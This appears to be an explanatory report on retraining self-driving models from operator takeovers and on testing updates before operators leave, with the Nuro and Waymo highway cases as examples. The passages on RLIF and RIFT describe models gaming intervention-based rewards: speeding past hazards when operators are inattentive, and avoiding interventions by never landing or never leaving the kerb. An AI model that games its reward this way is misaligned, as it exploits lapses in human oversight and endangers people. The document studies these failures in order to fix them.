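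World Engine can only rebuild kinds of danger that appear in its recordings. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) added new kinds by inserting a parked vehicle into a rebuilt street and having a pedestrian walk out from behind it. They trained the model on demonstrations from a rule-based program rather than with reinforcement learning. After each round, they measured where the model still failed and made more scenes of that kind.

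Five rounds of further training raised one model's share of collision-free plans from 39.0% to 76.5%. On a full-size car, safe passes rose from one in five to four in five. That is encouraging, but a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two versions were equally good.

Each scene had a twin with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When Luo, Sheng and colleagues left the twins out of training, the share of collision-free plans rose to 94.4%, because the model had learned to brake indiscriminately. With the twins included, unnecessary braking stayed at or below 1.3%. A company that rebuilds takeovers should also train on twins without the hazard, since dangerous situations are far more common in takeovers than in ordinary driving.

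### TakeVLA

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines copying with practice in a method called TakeVLA. The model takes in a camera image, writes a short description of what it should do and why, and then produces a driving plan. As in TakeAD, all the takeovers happened in a simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert.

1. The model drives. The expert takes over for 2.5 seconds if the model fails to slow behind another vehicle for half a second, if a collision is less than a second away, or if the car is stuck in dense traffic.
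2. Engineers label the second before each takeover with a written warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision. Nobody was correcting the driving yet, so this part has no example of better steering or braking.
3. The model learns from the warnings and the expert's driving. Takeover data makes up 20% of the examples, and the original training data makes up the rest.
4. The simulator rebuilds two seconds around each moment as moving boxes, without new camera images. The model proposes eight responses, and training favours those that score above the group's average.
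5. The updated model goes back to step 1, for three rounds in total.

The reward in step 4 subtracts points for collisions and for distance from the expert's path. The practice is therefore still partly imitation, and a response that is better than the expert's loses points if it is far from the expert's path.

On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, which Liu and colleagues also used to test TakeAD, the success rate rose from 64.84% to 73.73%, and the average time to collision increased by 11.76%. The model also depended less on a creep-forward rule like TakeAD's. Without the rule, its success rate was 68.20%, compared with 55.50% for the original model.

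Results from the first round show how much each step contributed.

| Steps included | Success rate | Driving score | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.84% | 84.79 | 7.23 s |
| Copying takeovers | 68.52% | 86.22 | 7.56 s |
| With more urgent wording | 68.04% | 86.73 | 7.53 s |
| With warnings before the takeover | 68.35% | 87.25 | 7.99 s |
| With practice in rebuilt scenes | 68.81% | 87.79 | 8.16 s |

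Copying the expert produced nearly all the improvement in success. Practice added about one successful route in 220, which could easily be chance. The early warnings increased the safety margin more, by almost half a second. Practice may help more when the corrections come from tired people rather than a program.

### Treating the intervention as a penalty

Reinforcement learning can also use a takeover without rebuilding the scene. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that people can often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. An operator who slams on the brakes just before a collision sets a poor example of driving but correctly identifies a dangerous situation.

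In RLIF, the action just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0. The model learns to choose actions that lead to fewer interventions in the long run. The human's driving stays in the data as experience, but the model isn't trained to imitate it. The penalty is the same whether the human's correction is clumsy or perfect.

An earlier paper, *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021), also penalised only the moment when the human stepped in, but added this penalty to an ordinary driving reward.

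Luo, Dong and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated robots and a real robot arm, not cars. In a simulated walking task, the expert could reach only about 20% of the best score. RLIF reached 103%, while HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, reached 12%. With a person supervising, the real arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

The simulated experts chose poor actions but were good at judging when to intervene. When they intervened at random instead, RLIF's score in the walking task fell from 103% to 19%. For a robotaxi company, this means RLIF can work much better with operators who steer badly than with operators who don't notice danger.

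### When operators miss the danger

Suppose a robotaxi often drives past a row of parked vans. If it keeps its speed, a pedestrian steps out dangerously close in 10 of every 100 passes, though nobody is hurt. If it slows down, no pass is dangerous, but operators take over in 5 of every 100 because they think the car is stuck.

| Behaviour | Dangerous passes | Total reward if operators notice 2 dangers in 10 | Total reward if they notice all 10 |
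|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 10 | −2 | −10 |
| Slows down | 0 | −5 | −5 |

When operators are inattentive, training favours keeping speed, because the car gets the same reward for the eight dangers they missed as for safe driving. Training favours slowing down only if operators notice more than half the dangers. This reward therefore becomes less reliable as the car improves and its operators become less attentive.

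The obvious fix is to penalise near misses that software finds in the recordings, whether or not anyone intervened. Recordings can't capture every consequence, but this stops the model from getting a full score just because the operator wasn't watching.

Interventions may not teach a model enough about its task, even if the operator notices every danger. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft using interventions triggered whenever it fell too fast near the ground. With RLIF, it learned to avoid the ground altogether instead of landing. Similarly, a robotaxi could avoid interventions by never leaving the kerb.

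Their remedy, RIFT, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. If that model can already roughly land, training can remove its dangerous habits without losing the purpose of the flight. RIFT also performed better than RLIF when interventions were late, missed or false, although the experiments used simulated supervisors rather than people. RIFT still depends on the original model, so if that model speeds past the vans, staying close to its behaviour won't teach it to slow down.

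### Choosing between copying and practice

| | Copying corrections | Practice in rebuilt scenes | Penalising interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Many takeovers with usable corrections | Few takeovers, each with detailed recordings | Many interventions and the driving between them |
| Computing cost | Usually lowest | Usually highest, because of rebuilding and rendering | Moderate, but it needs many supervised hours |
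| Dependence on the simulator | None for training | Heavy | None if training uses road data |
| Risk of learning the wrong goal | Late or needless corrections | Gaps in the reward and flaws in the scenes | Dangers that operators miss, or doing nothing |

Ren and colleagues used 11,162 takeovers to correct a model directly, while DRARL was trained in simulation on about five cases of each kind. A company can't conclude from this that a handful of recordings is enough, because DRARL dealt with two narrow situations and Ren and colleagues improved driving across many.

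Practice can take less computing time than training the original model. In the public World Engine experiment, it took 11 hours, compared with 179 for the base model, not counting the work of rebuilding the scenes. For Huawei's system, it took 15,000 processor-hours, compared with 40,000 for the original training. Copying does not require rebuilding scenes for training.

Penalising interventions requires less computing for scenes but more of the operators' time. *Trial without Error* (2017), an early study using Atari games, documented serious problems in scaling up human intervention during reinforcement learning. Letting a partly trained model explore freely on a public road would also be irresponsible, so a robotaxi company should apply these penalties to existing recordings or in a simulator.

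The methods can also be combined. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system that stores human corrections both as demonstrations and as experience for reinforcement learning. A robotaxi company could start by training its model to copy well-sorted corrections. Copying is cheaper and produced most of TakeVLA's first-round gain in success. The company could then rebuild the scenes where the operator acted too late or the copied response still fails, and train the model in them with a penalty for needless stops.

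## Testing an update and deciding when the operator can leave

A retrained model may handle every takeover situation it learned from and still drive worse than the version it replaces. Engineers therefore start with checks that can't hurt anyone, and let the model drive on public roads only after it passes them.

| Check, in order | What failure looks like | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers used in training | The car repeats the mistake, or avoids it by stopping for no reason | Recheck the cause and the rebuilt scene, then retrain |
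| Similar takeovers held back from training | The car passes the scenes it trained on and fails these | Train on more varied examples |
| Ordinary driving | More hard braking, slower trips, or mistakes the old version didn't make | Put more ordinary driving into the training |
| Closed course | The real car brakes later or steers differently than it did in simulation | Correct the simulator and repeat the earlier checks |
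| Limited release with operators | Operators take over for new reasons, or more often in one kind of place | Put the old version back in the cars |

Some companies end their testing with a formal decision. Zoox (2026) describes a "safety clearance" before every safety-relevant change to its software, hardware or operations. The company updates its safety case and checks that its estimated rates of collisions, injuries and deaths still meet its targets. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve criteria that the company applies to safety-relevant updates and to new areas and vehicles. Both procedures are sensible, but each company sets its own targets and judges whether it has met them.

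### From the training scenes to new ones

A model may pass the first check because it has memorised the scenes, so passing proves little. A failure is more informative because it may mean the model lacks an ability that no correction can supply. The TakeAD model, for example, couldn't tell a red light from a green one.

The second check needs takeovers that the model was not trained on. In the invented example of 14 takeovers near stopped buses, the company might train on ten and hold back four. A model that still fails in half of such situations would pass all four tests about one time in 16, so the company needs more test scenes. It also has to keep every variation of a held-back takeover out of the training data.

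*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn one simulated failure into many test scenes. A language model suggests what caused the failure and proposes changes to the weather, the route or the position of other road users. Fixed rules turn each proposal into a scene that the simulator can run. People then check whether the car failed for the same reason as before.

Checking the reason matters because the same symptom can have different causes. In one example, the car had collided with another road user who was in its way. A language model given only the type of failure produced a scene in which the car ran a red light. When also given the cause, it produced another collision of the original kind. Across six language models, providing the cause raised the share of scenes that clearly reproduced that cause by 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance. With borderline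 scenes included, the gain was 10.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

A company that uses such scenes should run the old software in them first. If the old version gets past the stopped bus safely, the new version's success doesn't show that the update fixed anything.

### Looking for lost skills

The third check should use a random sample of the fleet's normal driving, with the old and new versions driving the same scenes. Ren and colleagues found that copying human corrections improved their model overall but made it slightly worse at handling cars that cut in. An average score would have hidden that decline, so engineers need separate results for each kind of situation.

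Checking results separately for each category can produce false warnings. Nuro tests its driverless releases in 40 categories before they go onto public roads. Suppose a company compares two equally good versions in that many categories, and treats a result as a warning if luck alone would produce a result that bad at most 5% of the time. It should expect about two false warnings. Since a warning may also be real, the company should rerun those categories with new scenes rather than ignore them. It should also decide before testing how much worse a category may get, because a team that wants to release its update will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

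### From the track to the street

On a closed course, engineers can see what the car does when nobody intervenes, without endangering the public. Nuro (2025) describes its course in Las Vegas, where it can change the traffic lights and build the junctions it needs. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026) reports that Nuro's cars drove there with nobody on board while pedestrians crossed and other road users failed to give way. Track tests also expose errors in the simulator, such as brakes that respond more slowly in the real car than in simulation. But they cover only the dangers that engineers think to stage.

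For the limited release, a company might put the update in 20 cars in one district, with an operator in each. It should also run the old version on the same routes in the same weeks, because the effects of weather or roadworks could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the update. Ideally, the operators wouldn't know which version they had, since people who expect an improvement may relax. But they do need to know about dangerous weaknesses, so the daily briefing should cover those of both versions.

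### Does a fall from 20 takeovers to ten prove anything?

Suppose that during this release the old version needed 20 takeovers and the new one needed 10 over the same mileage. The drop may be luck, even though it looks like a large improvement.

1. There were 30 takeovers in total. If the two versions were equally good, each takeover would be equally likely to happen with either of them, like the toss of a coin.
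2. The chance of ten or fewer heads in 30 tosses is 4.9%.
3. The update could also have made the car worse, so the company should count an equally lopsided result in the other direction. That doubles the figure to 9.9%.

The two-sided p-value is about 0.10. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance. If the company kept testing until the counts were 40 and 20, the p-value would be about 0.01.

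The result doesn't show that the update failed, either. If an update really halved the takeover rate, a test of this size would reach significance at the 0.05 level less than half the time. The sensible response is to keep the release small and collect more miles. Even a very small p-value wouldn't show whether the software had improved or the operators had become less willing to intervene.

### What 50,000 miles without a serious event can show

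A second calculation concerns events so rare that the test may include none. If serious events occur independently, once every m miles on average, then:

chance of no events in 50,000 miles = e^(−50,000 / m)

A company whose cars have driven 50,000 miles without a serious event can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one per 16,700 miles. At that rate, the cars would average about three serious events in 50,000 miles, and the chance of having none would be about 5%.

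That is a very weak guarantee. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Los Angeles is 11 crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles, or one every 6.1 million miles. A company would need about 18 million miles without such a crash to show with the same confidence that its robotaxi is no worse. That would take more than a century at the pace of Nuro's California testing in the year to November 2025.

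The calculation also assumes that the cars ran the same software throughout. Miles driven before an update are only partial evidence about the updated version. If an operator was on board, the clean record reflects both the car and the operator. Simulating what would have happened without the takeovers, and adding the resulting crashes to the record, partly corrects for this.

### What California requires before the operator leaves

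California's minimum of 50,000 supervised miles must cover the whole operational design domain. For vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles an hour, the minimum is only 10,000. The California DMV also requires the company to submit its own assessment of the test data, along with:

- the number of system failures in the past year, with everything that contributed to each one
- the crash reports it sent to the federal regulator in that year
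- every hard-braking event in the same or a comparable domain
- a description of its safety case, with evidence on faults, on the safety of the system when nothing is broken, and on AI, cybersecurity and daily operations.

The department may ask outside experts to help review the safety case, and it can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk.

The required mileage can expose a car that is plainly not ready, and it makes the company test on the roads it wants to use, but it can't show that dangerous mistakes are rare. A hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would finish it in five days, quite possibly without meeting snow, a parade or a burst water main. The rules set no maximum number of failures, so the decision depends on how well the department can judge the company's explanations.

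After receiving its permit, a company still needs the department's approval to take its driverless test cars onto a new type of road or into a new area, or to raise their maximum speed by more than 15 miles an hour. New versions of the driving software are not on that list, even though they can change how the cars behave on every street.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it sets no minimum mileage. That standard is a better test than whether a car has driven 50,000 miles, but it is much harder to apply, because direct evidence would take millions of miles. A British regulator will have to rely heavily on simulations and the company's reasoning, as California's does, though California's minimum at least guarantees some driving on real roads. A limit on fleet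 size, like the 10 cars that Nevada allowed Tesla, also reduces the risk, because a small fleet can't do much harm while the evidence accumulates.

### Nuro, Uber and Lucid: eleven months with operators

The newest driverless test in California uses Nuro's software, Lucid's electric Gravity cars and Uber's app. The first tests with a driver began in December 2025, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Electrek reports that Uber employees could order rides with an operator at the wheel from April 2026.

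Nuro then got permission to test the Gravity without an operator. InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* dates this to April, while Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* dates it to May. The permit covers two counties, by day or night, at up to 45 miles an hour, including in light rain and fog. Engadget explains that it updated Nuro's existing permit, which was for a driverless delivery robot.

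Nuro didn't use the permit on public roads straight away. About six months later, on 24 November, the partners announced that they had begun driverless tests in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. In Houston, which is due to get the service later in 2027, operators are still at the wheel.

The partners had hoped to carry public passengers by the end of 2026 and now expect to start in the first quarter of 2027. Infobae quotes Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, as saying the company needed to refine the product and complete its final permits. The delay is mildly reassuring because it suggests the partners didn't put the launch date ahead of everything else.

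The order of the stages was sound, from the track to driving with operators, then empty cars, employee riders and finally the public. The quality of the evidence at each stage is harder to judge. California's last yearly disengagement reports end in November 2025, just before the Gravity tests began, so Nuro's poor figure of 646 miles per disengagement is weak evidence about this car. Infobae reports the driverless cars have better hardware and software than the ones that ran with operators. The upgrades may well make the cars safer, but the supervised miles were driven in a somewhat different car. Nuro says it assesses the risk of any change made after a release is cleared and tests the change further. After an upgrade like this one, a company should repeat at least the closed-course tests and some of the supervised driving before it removes the operator.

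### Waymo's highway failures

Waymo had years of experience running cars without operators when it began offering highway rides in November 2025, but it still started cautiously. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reports that only some riders had access at first, and that one passenger's car kept mostly to the right-hand lanes and never exceeded the 65 mph speed limit.

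In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade says his car sped up as it entered a construction zone that month and police chased it.

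Waymo stopped its highway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the recall document described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. According to Freedom Bunker, the reasons given in the document were that the cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a perception error and the second is a planning error, so an update could correct one and leave the other, and cars could still enter closed zones.

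After a software update, Waymo's cars returned to highways, beginning in Phoenix on 29 July. In August, the company expanded its service area in California, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and officers had to block its path with their cruisers.

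On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's highways, calling them an "imminent hazard". CBS News reports that the November incidents came after both an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures. Waymo then stopped highway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company is still testing on highways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

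The construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, as Waymo points out, but cones give road workers little protection from a car at highway speed, so the state was right not to wait for a crash. The failure also shows the limits of a company's own approval process. Waymo had published its twelve criteria months before the highway launch and presumably applied them to both that launch and the July update.

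### What supervised testing could have caught

Ordinary supervised driving could easily have missed the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets an active lane closure once every 1,000 highway miles and wrongly enters one closure in 100, or one every 100,000 miles on average. A supervised test of 50,000 miles would have about a 61% chance of ending with no wrong entries.

A company can do much better by looking for closures. Road agencies plan most of them, so the company could send cars with operators to 300 different ones. With the same failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would be about 95%. Operators could take over at the first cone, before the car drove in among the workers, and engineers could check from the recorded plan whether it was about to enter.

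The 300 closures would have to vary widely, with day and night work, moving crews, missing cones and heavy traffic alongside. Otherwise the test might never include a case where the planner gives more weight to avoiding another hazard than to staying out of the closed lane. A fleet also needs a stricter standard than one car does. If Waymo's cars met 50 closures a night and entered one in 1,000, a car would wrongly enter one about every 20 nights. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need to test about 3,000 different closures without a failure, which would realistically require adding simulated ones.

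Better detection of construction zones might not help at all with the police incident, because an officer who holds back traffic may use no cones or signs. Engineers could have run supervised cars through this situation with police on a closed course, repeating it with different vehicles and lights.

Supervised testing wouldn't have prevented seven cars from making similar mistakes on the same day. Cars with the same software tend to fail in the same place. Once one car has entered a closure or needed help next to one, the company should route every other car around that stretch of road until a person has checked it.

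The highway failures partly support Waymo's argument that testing with a driver can't replace driverless experience, since the failures became obvious only in a large driverless service. But construction zones are a well-known hazard, and after May the company knew exactly what to look for. Before it sent empty cars back in July, it should have shown that supervised cars could get through hundreds of closures that were new to them.

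### Did the school-bus fix hold?

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after several had passed school buses with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. A recall shows that a company has recognised a problem and changed its software, but not that the change worked.

To find out whether an update has reduced illegal passes of stopped school buses, a company needs to count how many stopped school buses its cars meet and how many they pass illegally. If the old software illegally passed one in 200, the cars would have to meet about 600 without a violation before the company could be 95% confident that the rate had improved. An update released in December soon runs into the school holidays, when the cars record no violations only because there are no school buses on the road.

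An update that only improved the car's detection of buses wouldn't prevent violations like the one the NTSB examined, which followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. A proper test would therefore include the remote staff, for example by sending them recorded scenes of stopped buses among their ordinary requests and counting the wrong answers. Every violation after the update also needs its own investigation, because it may result from the old fault or from a new one with the same symptom.

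### Should the operator stay longer?

Waymo's highway record is a good argument for keeping operators in the car longer. The cars' failures appeared months after the launch and again after a fix. Signs and cones usually come into view well before the closed lane, so an operator would have had time to keep the car out. Keeping operators for another six months would also have produced recordings of how people drive around the closures.

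An operator who has become inattentive after months of watching a good car can still prevent some dangerous mistakes, although the usual objection is that the company would be paying for very little protection. Suppose a car makes five dangerous mistakes in a million miles. An attentive operator who catches 90% of them prevents 4.5, while a bored one who catches 30% prevents 1.5.

The reply is much stronger when a company relies on operators who aren't watching, as Uber did with its braking delay in Tempe. If a company accepts riskier software because someone is at the wheel, and that person isn't paying attention, the test can be more dangerous than running better software with no operator.

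An operator's value depends largely on how much warning they get. Someone whose attention has drifted may still notice a line of cones in time, but will probably miss a pedestrian who steps out a second and a half before impact. This is a good reason to keep operators on highways with roadworks after they have left quiet streets, even though highway driving is duller. The company should test this by staging faults of each kind and recording how many its operators catch after an hour or more of uneventful driving.

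For each type of road, a company could let the operator leave when:

- the current version, without further changes, has passed all five checks
- no serious group of takeovers is still open, and simulations of the latest takeovers show no crashes that the operators prevented
- the car has passed enough varied examples of each known hazard, such as closures, school buses and police directing traffic
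- remote staff and local emergency crews have practised with a stranded car
- people who don't answer for the launch date have approved the decision.

If operators have stopped catching staged faults but the car isn't ready to drive without an operator, the company should shorten their shifts, add a second person or suspend the test rather than remove the operators.

The company should first remove operators from a few cars, on the easiest streets and at the quietest hours. It should decide in advance what would bring them back. A single entry into a closed work zone should suspend driverless driving on that type of road until engineers have found the cause. Bringing operators back is possible only if the company still has trained operators and cars with steering wheels, so it shouldn't give up either as soon as the first driverless rides go well.
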